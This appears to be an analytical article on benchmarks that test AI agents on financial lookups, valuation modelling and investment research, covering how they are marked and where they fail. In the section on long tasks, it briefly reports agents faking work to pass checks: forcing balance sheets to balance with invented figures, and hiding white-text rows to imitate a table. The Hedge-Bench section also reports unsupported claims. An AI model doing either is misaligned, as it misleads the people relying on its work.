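| Share splits | Calder's earnings per share for 2025, asked after each share becomes two | $1.20 before the split, $0.60 after it |
| Units | A company's closing share price in March 2020 | 0.22 (right), or 0.22 million |
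| Segment and group totals | Microsoft's commercial cloud revenue in fiscal 2019 | $38.1bn (right), $32.6bn for "Server products and cloud services", or $125.8bn for the whole group |
| GAAP and adjusted figures | Calder's EBITDA for 2025 | $150m, or $180m with Calder's own adjustments |

A fiscal year is a company's own accounting year, and Smith & Wesson's ends in April. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) uses a question about one of the company's quarters to show how agents go wrong. However, the paper lists that quarter as January to March 2015, although a quarter that ends in April starts in February.

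The Microsoft figures and the share price come from *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021). Microsoft spreads its commercial cloud revenue over several rows of the table and gives the $38.1 billion figure only in the text underneath. A real model gave the answer "0.22 million".

Question writers can remove some of these traps. Those working on *FinSearchComp*, a benchmark from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, had a guide to ambiguous wording (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). They have to write "fiscal year 2024" instead of "2024", because the fiscal years of companies such as Nvidia don't match the calendar year. They must also name the currency and unit, and say whether a company's income follows GAAP. They ask only for share prices as they stood on the day, because databases adjust old prices in different ways. For a bond future, the marker accepts both 113.265625 and 113'08'5,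 the market's notation for 113 and 8.5 thirty-seconds.

A question that names the fiscal year is fair but not much easier, since the model still has to find out when that year ended.

### When the question comes with the page

The earliest of these tests, from 2021, required no searching beyond a single page. For one of them, *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about pages from the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. They kept only pages with at most one table and left out tables of more than 20 rows.

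Each author also wrote the calculation as a short program of up to five steps. Chen and colleagues could therefore mark either the result or the program. A model can get the right result by luck, but marking the program can penalise a valid method that differs from the author's. The best system of the time got 65% of the results right, compared with 91% for two outside experts and 51% for crowd workers without financial training.

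The questions aren't always ones an analyst would ask. One is how the number of shares that vested at Garmin (became the property of employees) changed between 2005 and 2006. The program divides the value of the shares that vested each year by the average value of the options Garmin granted that year, and then subtracts:

9,413 ÷ 20.01 − 8,249 ÷ 9.48 = −399.7

The arithmetic is correct, but the result isn't the change in the number of shares, because awards that vest in one year were mostly granted in earlier years, when they had different values.

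TAT-QA pairs each table with at least two paragraphs of text. About 30 students of finance and similar subjects wrote its 16,552 questions. Zhu and colleagues give no credit for a number with the wrong scale, so "0.22 million" earns nothing if the answer should not be in millions. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping text, their best model scored 58.0 and people scored 90.8.

They also examined 100 of the model's mistakes. Even with a single table, the model had picked the wrong figures or missed some it needed in 84 of them, and it had calculated wrongly in only nine.

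Neither test separates current models well, as the nearly identical scores of the four Qwen3 models showed.

### When the model has the filing

The filings behind the public questions of FinanceBench, a 2023 benchmark from the AI-testing company Patronus AI, average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies. Two annotators copied up to 18 standard measures from each annual report, and software combined these into 7,983 questions, such as what PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation was as a percentage of its revenue. Other annotators answered 25 standard questions about each of 37 companies, such as whether it had paid a dividend in the last year, and wrote 1,323 new questions about particular companies.

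The research team tested models on 150 of the questions and marked every answer by hand as right, wrong or missing. They accepted small rounding differences and valid answers that differed from the reference answer. GPT-4-Turbo answered far more of the same questions correctly when it had less searching to do.

| What GPT-4-Turbo received | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 9% | 3% | 88% |
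| Passages retrieved from all the filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Passages retrieved from the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| The whole filing | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The pages with the evidence | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The paper's best-known result, that GPT-4-Turbo failed 81% of the questions, comes from the second row. Most of those failures were refusals, which waste an analyst's time but don't put a wrong number into a valuation. When given the whole filing, the model almost always answered but was wrong more often. Islam and colleagues also found that putting the question before the filing instead of after it lowered the model's score from 78% to 25%, a larger difference than most of those between models.

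Many of the 150 questions are plain lookups. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) excluded nine questions with broken or missing source documents, sorted the other 141 by difficulty, and found that 53 ask for a single figure. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are simplistic, but they meant the benchmark as a minimum standard.

### When the model has a database

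An analyst with access to a financial database may never open the filing. FinRetrieval, by Kim and Huang of Daloopa, tests whether agents can use the company's database. Daloopa sells figures extracted from the filings of more than 4,000 companies.

Software drew 500 figures at random, from companies in 41 countries. GPT-5.1 wrote a question about each figure, using the neighbouring rows in the database and a screenshot of the source document with the figure highlighted. One question asks for the value of the raw materials that the German chemicals company Covestro held at the end of 2020 (€537 million). Kim and Huang left out figures that software had tagged without a human check and figures that Daloopa had calculated instead of copying, which together made up about 9% of the database.

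To answer, an agent only has to find the company, then the right series of figures, then the value for the period. GPT-5.2 marks the answer right or wrong and treats "$1.5 billion" and "1,500 million" as equal. Kim and Huang reread all 524 answers from agents with database access that GPT-5.2 had marked wrong, and found 13 marking mistakes. They didn't check the answers it had marked right, so the scores may be slightly too high.

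With the database and extra time to reason, the best model from each of three companies scored between 89% and 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 came first and missed 46 questions, 29 of them because it fetched the wrong period. Daloopa names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so it files the year from April 2022 to March 2023 under 2022. The model looked under 2023, as someone new to the database easily could.

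This convention probably explains most of the gap between countries. Claude scored 93.4% on US companies and 87.8% on others, but among companies whose fiscal year ends in December, the scores were 95.6% and 95.8%. It got only 11 of 17 right for companies whose fiscal year ends in March, which is common in Japan.

Agents also look up forecasts under the wrong period. In March 2021 the software company Domo predicted revenue of at least $56.5 million for its next quarter. The database stores that forecast under the period in which Domo announced it, so agents that searched under the quarter it covered found a later prediction of $60 million instead.

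FinRetrieval's design is circular because its answers come from the same Daloopa database that the agents search. If Daloopa had copied a figure wrongly, the benchmark would mark an agent right for returning the error and wrong for returning the correct figure from the filing.

### When the model has only the web

In FinSearchComp, Hu and colleagues leave the search entirely to the model. The benchmark has 635 questions across three types of task, with 337 in its Global subset and 298 in its Greater China subset.

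| Task | Global | Greater China | Example | Time an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | 134 | 110 | IBM's latest closing price | 1–2 minutes |
| Simple historical lookup | 119 | 100 | Starbucks' total assets on 27 September 2020 | 5–10 minutes |
| Complex historical investigation | 84 | 88 | The month between January 2010 and April 2025 in which the S&P 500 rose most | 15–60 minutes |

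Fifty finance experts drafted and checked the questions, and 20 senior experts settled disagreements. After one expert wrote a question and its answer, one or two others solved it without seeing the answer. This is a stronger check than BigFinanceBench's, whose reviewers knew which figure to expect. It was practical because the questions are short. The whole dataset took about 240 hours of expert time, or 23 minutes per question.

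Live data can't have a fixed reference answer, so for each question the experts wrote code that fetches the current value when the marking takes place. Hu and colleagues ran these tests after the markets had closed and set a tolerance band for each kind of asset:

- For shares and the main stock indices, the answer may differ only by rounding.
- For other regional indices, any value between the day's high and low counts as right.
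- For exchange rates, the band is the day's high and low plus a margin, because data providers quote slightly different rates.

An AI judge then marks the answer right or wrong. Its instructions are to check the number but not the date, so an exchange rate from that morning can pass as the latest one. The judge agreed with human markers on about 92% of the live-data answers and at least 95% of the historical ones.

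Hu and colleagues tested 2025 models between 1 and 20 August of that year. For comparison, 50 experts who hadn't worked on the questions answered them with search tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each average gives the three tasks equal weight.

| Subset and task | Experts | Grok 4 | GPT-5 Thinking | DouBao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, live data | 100 | 87.3 | 76.9 | 61.2 |
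| Global, simple lookup | 73.3 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 33.6 |
| Global, complex investigation | 51.4 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 22.6 |
| **Global, average** | 75.0 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 39.1 |
| Greater China, live data | 100 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 88.3 |
| Greater China, simple lookup | 88.1 | 67.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Greater China, complex investigation | 76.7 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| **Greater China, average** | 88.3 | 51.9 | 46.4 | 54.2 |

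The best model on the Global subset scored 6.1 points below the experts. On the Greater China subset, the best model was ByteDance's own DouBao, which scored 34.1 points below them. The experts' lead on the Global questions came almost entirely from the two easier tasks, and Grok 4 matched the experts on complex investigations.

That tie may reflect the experts' tools more than Grok's ability. One question asks for every day from 2020 to 2024 on which gold fell by more than $80, which takes a minute with a table of daily prices but an afternoon without one. Some of the complex questions are based on tables in a professional database, which could explain why the experts who had only search tools got barely half of them right.

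Models have since improved. *Financial Search and Analysis on FinSearchComp T2/T3*, a list of published results on the website Wizwand, shows two models at about 74% on the historical tasks in March 2026. Counting every question equally, Grok 4 had scored about 54% on those tasks and the experts about 73%. If the list covers both subsets, the best models caught up with the experts within seven months.

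According to *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), FinSearchComp's right-or-wrong marking doesn't show where a model went wrong. FinFIRST, which came out in September, has 123 questions in Chinese and English, and its rubrics give separate points for sources, figures and calculations. One question asks for Meta's share of US social media advertising, and finding the figures earns 50 of its 100 points.

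Across 15 models, 17.5% of the correct answers lacked complete evidence. But the judge receives only the final response, so some models may have found the evidence and not cited it.

All 15 models also scored lower on calculating and presenting the answer than on finding the figures. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest rubric score, earned 89.0% of the points for finding the figures and 82.7% for calculating and presenting the answer. As in BigFinanceBench, wrong inputs may account for part of this gap.

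### How much data access is worth

Kim and Huang tested each model on the same 500 questions with and without Daloopa's database. All the models could search the web. The table shows their scores with extended reasoning.

| Model | Web search only | Web search and database | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% | 21.4 |

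Claude's gain is so large because its web tool returned only short extracts from search results, while the other two could open pages and read tables in PDFs. Claude also gave up on 55% of the questions, sometimes after the right figure had appeared in an extract. All the agents had at most two minutes per question, which penalises slow searches. For a model with a good web tool, the database added about 20 points.

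An earlier comparison, Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, also had 500 questions, each with one number as the answer. It tested chatbots from 2025 in their own apps. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 91.6% with the database and 31.4% without it. ChatGPT had the highest score without the database, 64.2%.

These scores require an exact match. Grok was marked wrong on the 2022 adjusted EBITDA of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company, because it answered 1,459 million reais instead of 1,458.7 million. If answers within 1% count as right, Claude scores 94.7% with the database and 67.5% without it. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 27, so more than half of it came from rounding and formatting.

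The database may also help an agent read the question the way Daloopa does. One question asks for the overseas building orders of Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, at the end of fiscal 2022. The expected answer is ¥10,969 million. Grok answered ¥14,569 million and dated it to March 2023. That is the end of fiscal 2022 under the naming rule that Kim and Huang describe, but Daloopa counted Grok's answer as the figure for fiscal 2023. Daloopa sells the product that wins both comparisons, so a test using another company's data would be more convincing.

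Hu and colleagues, who have no database to sell, also found large gains from tools, though mostly on easy questions. Without web search, every model scored zero on questions about live data in the Global subset. Search added an average of 40.8 points on live data, 29.0 on simple lookups and 8.1 on complex investigations.

They also compared DeepSeek-R1 in two apps, one with a financial data plugin and one without. The app with the plugin scored 69.2% on live data, against 37.3% for the other, but both scored about 14% on complex investigations. The apps may differ in other ways, but a data feed seems to help most when it contains the exact answer.

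A score on a lookup benchmark therefore measures a model together with its tools. A firm that pays for a database would learn little from a web-only score, and the 91% would mislead a firm without one.

### Whether lookups are still worth testing

Lookups are the easiest questions to check and to produce in large numbers. Two annotators supplied the figures for most of FinanceBench, and a language model wrote all of FinRetrieval's questions.

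Critics say such tests measure text search. The complaint is fair for a question like the one about Covestro's raw materials, which a model can answer without judging whether the company holds too much stock. The tests are also running out of room to measure improvement, with scores above 95% on companies with a December year-end. Vals AI's second Finance Agent benchmark, which requires models to use the figures they find, still leaves plenty of room.

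The argument for keeping questions that test whether a model finds the right figure is that every later step depends on that figure. Suppose Calder splits each share into two, so that it has 100 million shares at $15. The analyst's valuation of all the shares, $1,716 million, now comes to $17.16 each, 14% above the market price. A model that takes the old count of 50 million from the last 10-K gets $34.32, more than twice the market price, even though its multiple, EBITDA and division are all correct.

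The models tested on BigFinanceBench differed mainly in how often they found the right inputs. A separate lookup score helps developers tell a search problem from a reasoning problem, which they can't do from a single score for a whole valuation.

Lookup tests would be more useful if their makers stopped drawing figures at random. Most random figures come from companies with ordinary years and unrevised accounts, where models rarely fail. A set made up of restated revenues, recent share splits and fiscal years ending in March would be much harder to pass, and its answers would be just as easy to check.

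## Testing valuation and financial modelling

Once a model has found Calder's figures, it has to use them to value the company. Analysts mostly use one of two methods, and both depend on choices that competent analysts make differently.

### How far a valuation moves with its assumptions

A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation adds up the cash that a business will generate in future. Later cash counts for less, because investors want a return for waiting and for taking risk. The yearly return they want is the discount rate. If the cash grows at the same rate forever, the sum reduces to

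value of the business = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose Calder will generate $100 million next year. The last column subtracts its $300 million of net debt and divides by its 50 million shares.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Value of the business | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2% | $1,429m | $22.57 |
| 9% | 3% | $1,667m | $27.33 |
| 8% | 3% | $2,000m | $34.00 |

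Calder's shares trade at $30, so an analyst who believes either of the first two rows would sell, and one who believes the third would buy. Each row changes one assumption by one percentage point, and nobody can look up the right value for either assumption. Analysts usually forecast the first five or ten years individually and use the formula only for later years, but much of the value can still depend on the formula. In the first row, 72% of the value comes from cash that arrives after the fifth year.

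Valuing Calder by its competitors' multiples gives a result that depends on which competitors the analyst chooses. Suppose four of them trade at 10, 11, 13 and 14 times EBITDA. The median is 12, which gives $34.32 a share on the analyst's EBITDA of $168 million. If the analyst leaves out the competitor with the lowest multiple because it is much smaller, the median rises to 13 and the value to $37.68. Leaving out the one with the highest multiple instead gives a median of 11 and a value of $30.96.

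A question that specifies these assumptions, as the Udemy forecast does, mostly tests lookups and arithmetic. Leaving them to the AI model requires a way to grade its judgement.

### Supplying the assumptions

Vals AI mostly gives models the assumptions to use. For example, the Finance Agent v2 question about whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri states the cost savings, margins and valuation to assume. Models still had to find the other inputs, and the best score on the financial modelling and precedents categories in June 2026 was 23%.

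Vals AI compared two models' attempts at one DCF question. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks. GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, and its numbers were close to the rubric's targets but not close enough to earn credit. Small differences in a DCF's inputs can produce larger differences in its result. For example, rounding Calder's discount rate from 8.6% to 9% would lower the value of the business by nearly 6%.

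*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) supplies the assumptions for much larger tasks. The agent receives a workbook with instructions and inputs, builds a complete spreadsheet model and answers questions that software can mark. The benchmark has 101 tasks, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

One benchmark requires a day-by-day forecast of a company's accounts for ten years, a DCF valuation and answers to 130 questions. No step is hard by itself. For example, a cost that averages $100 a day but occurs only on weekdays has to appear as $140 on each weekday. The valuation date is 20 July 2027, but Excel's standard discounting function gives the value on 31 December 2026. At a 9% discount rate, moving the valuation forward by those 201 days would add almost 5%, or about $70 million for a business worth $1,429 million.

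The best agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder. Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of all the agents' failures to misread instructions, 28% to poor professional judgement and only 11% to building the model wrongly. In the ten-year task, seven agents gave the company's share capital balance, 933.6 million, when the correct answer was the cash movement, 26.4 million. Tasks with fixed assumptions therefore still test more than arithmetic, although much of the rest is careful reading.

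Poeltl and colleagues also mark whether another analyst could use the workbook, and the top agent passed only 16% of tasks on both counts. The one agent that answered all 130 questions correctly failed the task, partly because its model broke when key inputs changed substantially. The researchers warn against reading much into the share of criteria met, because an agent that returned the original workbook unchanged would score around 50%.

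### Conventions and missing information

For *FinanceQA*, Mateega, Georgescu and Tang (2025), of the data company AfterQuery, had former investment professionals write three kinds of question. Some questions leave out an assumption on purpose. The conceptual ones can be answered without documents. For example, a company valued at 2 times its sales and 5 times its EBITDA must have an EBITDA margin of 40%.

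The basic questions test accounting conventions on extracts from Costco's annual report. One convention is to use the average of the opening and closing amounts owed when calculating how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. Suppose Calder owed its suppliers $70 million at the start of the year and $90 million at the end, and the goods it sold that year cost $600 million. The average of $80 million gives 49 days, while the year-end figure gives 55.

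The third kind requires an assumption because the figure isn't in the report. One question is the value of Costco's variable lease assets, which relate to rent that changes from year to year. Costco reports the yearly cost of these leases but no asset, so the expected answer scales up from its ordinary leases:

variable lease assets = operating lease assets × (variable lease cost ÷ operating lease cost)

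This estimate is reasonable, but it isn't the only reasonable one. US accounting rules generally keep rent that depends on sales or use off the balance sheet, so an analyst could defend an answer of zero. Mateega and colleagues give credit only for an exact match, so a model that makes a different assumption scores the same as one that makes none.

The four models tested got between 2% and 4% of the assumption questions right. The percentages imply that 46 of the 148 questions were of this type, so each model answered one or two correctly. OpenAI's o1 did best overall, at 48.7%, because it answered 86% of the conceptual questions correctly. Training GPT-4o on 9,078 similar examples raised its score on the assumption questions from 2% to 15%, which suggests that some of the failures came from not knowing which assumption the question writers preferred.

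The much higher scores for later models on AfterQuery's *FinanceArena* leaderboard are probably results for the entire test, listed under the wrong heading. The leaderboard shows o3 at 54.1% under "Assumption-Based", but the same page gives an average of about 8.4% for that kind of question. Nearly all the listed scores also correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 148.

### Tasks that take days

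Analysts often spend days on a valuation. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), of the financial data company S&P Global and its AI subsidiary Kensho, built FrontierFinance (modelling) from 25 such jobs. It has five tasks for each of five types of model: forecasts of a company's three main financial statements, discounted cash flow (DCF) models, merger models, lenders' models of whether a borrower can repay, and models of leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a company largely with borrowed money.

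In the published example, a private equity firm is considering a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. The task sets the price at $210 a share and specifies the size and cost of each loan, the tax rate and the multiple at which the firm will sell the company. The agent has to forecast revenue and costs for five years using its own judgement and explain every assumption. Since the purchase and sale multiples are equal, the firm's return depends heavily on that forecast.

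The rubric grades the reasoning behind a forecast instead of comparing the forecast with an expert's figures. A revenue forecast earns 15 points if it builds on detailed growth drivers and explains them, 10 if it is well reasoned but less detailed, and 5 if the growth rates are arbitrary. Consistent fonts and headings also earn 15 points, and copying the historical figures correctly from permitted sources earns up to 100. Some mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal year, reduce the whole score to zero.

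Professionals with two to five years of experience completed ten of the 25 tasks, taking an average of 18.3 hours per task. The earlier estimate for all 25 was 12.5 hours per task. Graders then compared the professionals' work with that of two models from the spring.

| | Average score | Average time | Quicker to rebuild than to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
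| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 0.97 hours | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.71 hours | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the professional on three of the ten tasks, but the conditions weren't equal. The professionals were unpaid and couldn't use their usual spreadsheet plug-ins. A finance expert graded their work, while data annotators supervised by an analyst graded the models' work.

Grading one spreadsheet took more than 2.5 hours, so Krumdick and colleagues also tried an AI judge. It consistently gave the models higher marks than people did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' scores when it used the rubric and 0.20 when it did not.

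Hahn and colleagues supply many of the assumptions in DeepFinance too, but the agent has to find them among the files. In the published sample, a manager needs a price for a company called Corliss before a meeting that afternoon. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and $3 million more if two new parts go into production. The agent gets 18 files, including ledgers, emails and a chat export.

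The main decision is whether to count the future earnings from the new parts. The buyer's pricing framework, one of the files, sets an 80% threshold for the probability that the parts go ahead. Both parts need one shared approval, which has a 95% chance of being granted, and each needs its own trial, which has a 90% chance of success. The probability that both go ahead is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%, so the analyst leaves out their earnings. That gives an EBITDA of $7.52 million, and the rubric accepts $7.51 million to $7.53 million.

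This is a clever way to make judgement checkable, and many firms have such rules. But it doesn't test the hardest part of valuing Calder, which is choosing a growth rate for the next 30 years, because no file contains the right one.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 54.3% on DeepFinance at $1.17 a task, about a sixth of what the leader, GPT-6 Astra, cost.

Two other benchmarks use stricter marking. One is *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Surge AI, which gives agents short requests of the kind a colleague would send, with a median of about 20 files. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 23.9% of its attempts at the finance tasks, and would have passed 58.3% if meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough. But under that looser standard, an attempt could pass despite failing the most important criterion.

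Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, has since built a simulated bank. According to Toulon's *Frontier AI models are struggling to do even the most junior bankers’ work*, the agent must find its assignment among an average of more than 1,300 emails, build a financial model and send it to the right person before a deadline. Corrections arrive while it works, such as an instruction to replace 44.50 with 48.00. Claude Opus 5 completed about 11% of the tasks to a passable standard, although the three best models scored around 70% when partial credit was counted.

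| Benchmark | Tasks | Hours per task | Best result by a model | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | 100 | 5 | 16% | Work that bankers would nearly be willing to send |
| DAYJOB (finance) | 80 | 16.6 | 23.9% | Attempts that meet every criterion |
| FrontierFinance (modelling) | 25 | 18.3 | 70.9% | Rubric points, marked by people |
| DeepFinance | 21 | 27.1 | 57.6% | Criteria met |
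| Handshake AI's simulated bank | Not reported | 15–30 | About 11% | Passable attempts |

The percentages don't rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because much of the spread comes from the differences shown in the last column and the models were released at different times. Marking also affects scores on short tasks. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3.7 Flash passes 71.3% of the investment banking tasks, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. Those tasks take a person 1.4 hours on average and typically have fewer than three criteria, Lau and colleagues found, so an agent has far fewer chances to fail.

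### What went wrong in the long tasks

Many failures began with a wrong input. In one DeepFinance task, agents started from the wrong earnings figure but otherwise correctly calculated how much a company could borrow. In another, they correctly applied the payment rules for a drug royalty, but to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel.

A DAYJOB task shows how such a mistake can reverse the advice. Grok 4.6 had to decide whether a furniture retailer should open new stores. It built a DCF for three sites and recommended opening one with borrowed money, which would take debt to 2.66 times earnings, below the lender's limit of 3.00. But the forecasts it used for five existing stores had added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them. With the signs corrected, the loan would push debt above the limit.

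One early mistake can make an answer fail many criteria, as in the Udemy question, so Hahn and colleagues warn against counting each failed check as a separate reasoning error.

Agents also found evidence but didn't use it. The sale terms for Corliss let the buyer choose the completion date. Waiting until 1 April changes how the shareholders divide the money, which lowers the price the buyer needs to pay from $52.06 million to $50.80 million. This appears to be the $1.25 million saving that every frontier model missed in every attempt, although several had noticed that the buyer could choose the date.

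Other failures were in the spreadsheets. Lau and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 entered most of the key values as fixed numbers, so changing the purchase price would change nothing else. In FrontierFinance (modelling), agents made balance sheets balance by inserting invented figures. One agent used about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function.

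The professionals made few errors of this kind. Their weakness was forecasting. Some held costs at a fixed percentage of sales or extended a short historical average despite a visible trend. Some of the mistakes in Handshake AI's simulated bank were ordinary office errors, such as forgetting to attach the workbook.

### The cost of using so few tasks

DeepFinance can't separate its top four models, partly because it has so few tasks. Their scores are within 3.3 points of each other, while the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 49.5% to 66.2%. Running each task ten times, as Hahn and colleagues did, reduces the effect of luck within a task but doesn't show how a model would do on other tasks.

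The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take about 84 tasks. Experts would need nearly 2,300 hours to complete them all once. Separating models three points apart would take several times more tasks, though comparing the models on the same tasks reduces that number somewhat.

A small benchmark also can't cover much of the profession. FrontierFinance (modelling) has two human-graded tasks for each type of financial model, too few to show whether GPT-5.4 is better at merger models than at DCFs. If one of the two companies has unusually messy accounts, the score for that type may depend more on those accounts than on the AI's ability.

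Short questions are better for ranking models and finding which steps they do badly, while long tasks are better for checking whether a model can combine the steps. Twenty long tasks may be enough to show that a model usually can't, but they become less useful as models improve and the aim becomes finding which of two good models fails less often.

### When a sound model differs from the expert's

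Most of these benchmarks compare at least some of an agent's choices with one expert's solution. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, checked whether professionals would pass such a test. They had 1,001 valuation workbooks that analysts had built for commercial work, including more than one workbook for each of 65 companies. For each of these companies, they used one analyst's workbook as the answer key and marked another's against it, with normal tolerances such as 10% for the share price and half a percentage point for the discount rate.

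The median score was 0.33. The analysts agreed least on the discount rate, which was within tolerance in only 13% of comparisons. Lu and colleagues also compared share prices in 14 cases where both analysts had used accounts from the same year, and the two prices were never within 10% of each other.

The median gap in discount rates was 1.47 percentage points. For Calder, with growth of 2%, lowering the discount rate by that much, from 9% to 7.53%, raises the value per share from $22.57 to $30.17. A benchmark with a single reference answer would mark one of these analysts wrong, although a gap of this size is ordinary.

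Widening the tolerance doesn't solve this. With tolerances four times as wide, a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70, and almost any recommendation would pass with a 40% margin on the share price.

Lu and colleagues therefore built GAUGE, a benchmark that marks the two kinds of work differently. Software checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and a serious structural error caps the total score. One workbook passed 96% of the checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years, so it got 40 instead of 60. Judgements such as the discount rate get full marks if they fall within a range that professionals use. An AI judge marks the written reasoning.

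The discount rate must be within 3.74 percentage points of the reference analyst's figure and must also fit the rates that analysts use for that industry. If the reference rate for Calder were 9%, the first condition alone would allow 5.26% to 12.74%, which with growth of 2% gives values from $13 to $55 a share. The industry condition narrows this range by an amount that depends on the industry. Lu and colleagues tested the industry ranges on professionals' values that they had held back. The ranges accepted 81% of these values, but rejected only 66% of values deliberately shifted by twice the typical disagreement.

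People with more experience scored higher on the benchmark. Twelve senior analysts averaged 88.3, 18 junior analysts 66.0 and 25 finance students 43.2. The best of the 24 agents tested in July, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4. Every agent did better on mechanical checks than on judgement, with a median gap of 26 points, compared with 3.6 for the senior analysts.

A value inside the range can still be a guess. About 40% of the agents' discount rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in the professionals' workbooks. An agent that answered 9% for every company would probably get credit for many of them. Training on GAUGE's examples raised one model's valuation score by 8.4 points but lowered its assumptions score by 4.9 points, so the model seems to have learned what plausible numbers look like without learning how to derive them.

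Grading the reasons for each assumption, as Krumdick and colleagues do for Electronic Arts, tests judgement more directly. But experts also disagree about what a good answer should contain. The committees of bankers that Lau and colleagues asked to write rubrics for BankerToolBench struggled to agree, and similar tasks ended up with very different criteria. The rubrics became more consistent only after the bankers received templates, target weights and drafts written by a language model. Comparing forecasts with what later happens avoids these disagreements, but it takes years and rewards luck.

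A benchmark maker could also test judgement by changing one fact and running the task again. If Calder loses the customer that buys a third of its spare parts, analysts will still disagree about its value, but nearly all will lower their estimates. A marker could check the direction and rough size of the change without deciding which original valuation was right.

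## Testing investment theses and research reports

Two good analysts can disagree about whether to buy shares in Calder Pumps, so benchmark makers can't grade the decision with an answer key. Some instead use the reasoning of experts who have discussed the company, or a list of points that a good answer should contain. Others compare a report's predictions with what happens later, or ask a judge which of two reports is better.

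### Following analysts' reasoning

Cho and colleagues built Hedge-Bench's 102 tasks from recorded phone calls between professional investors. Trata, the firm behind the benchmark, connects two investors who know the same company, and they discuss it anonymously as part of their own research. The agent gets a topic and a folder of filings, earnings-call transcripts and news from before the call.

A rubric divides each topic into three or four themes, and each theme into "required moves", which are specific points the answer has to make. One theme is why the radio frequencies of Iridium, a satellite company, give it an advantage with military customers. Its three required moves are to say that the signals get through storms and foliage, that they are more reliable than high-frequency broadband for voice and small amounts of data, and that they suit vehicles that often lose their line of sight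 to a satellite.

An answer covers a theme with n moves if the number it makes is at least

max(1, min(n − 1, 3))

To count as covered, a theme with three moves needs two of them, and a theme with four or more needs three. The number of themes covered determines the score.

| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Covers every theme and reconciles conflicting evidence |
| 3 | Covers every theme |
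| 2 | Covers at least two themes |
| 1 | Covers one theme |
| 0 | Covers no theme |

In a task with four themes, an answer that covers three gets the same 2 points as an answer that covers two.

Moves based on invented facts don't count. The AI judge opens the files that the answer cites, flags every specific claim it can't find there, and marks any move that depends on a flagged claim as "tainted".

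| Theme | Moves made | Tainted | Moves that count | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for spare parts | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Competitors | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Restructuring costs | 3 | 1 | 2 | No |

Cho and colleagues say that an answer with an invented fact loses credit only for the move that fact supports. Here, the agent also loses a theme, which lowers the score from 4 to 2 if the answer reconciles the evidence. The same invention under the first theme would not have lowered the score.

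The rule has a large effect on the comparison between models.

| Model | Themes covered | Moves made | Moves that count | Attempts with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.4% | 66.8% | 54.9% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 52.4% | 49.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.5% | 50.9% | 36.9% | 93.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 makes 14 percentage points more of the moves than GPT-5.5, but its lead falls to 5 points after excluding the moves that don't count. Haiku makes almost as many moves as GPT-5.5, but over a quarter of them don't count. Some of the flagged claims may be true, because the judge also flags a fact if the agent read it in one file and cited another.

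Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of perfect answers, but it was still below 16%. This is roughly what its coverage of single themes would predict. A model that covers each theme 56.4% of the time, independently, covers every theme in 18% of attempts if there are three themes and 10% if there are four. The models did worst on risk questions, averaging 1.23 points, and best on valuation questions, averaging 1.61.

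Cho and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for using AI judges, which they say add "noise and circularity", and call their own grading deterministic. But Gemini 3.1 Pro decides which claims to flag, which moves an answer makes and whether it reconciles the evidence. It accepts different wordings if it judges that they convey the same point. Only the step from these decisions to a score is deterministic. Cho and colleagues also turned off the judge's randomness setting, which makes its verdicts more repeatable but no more accurate.

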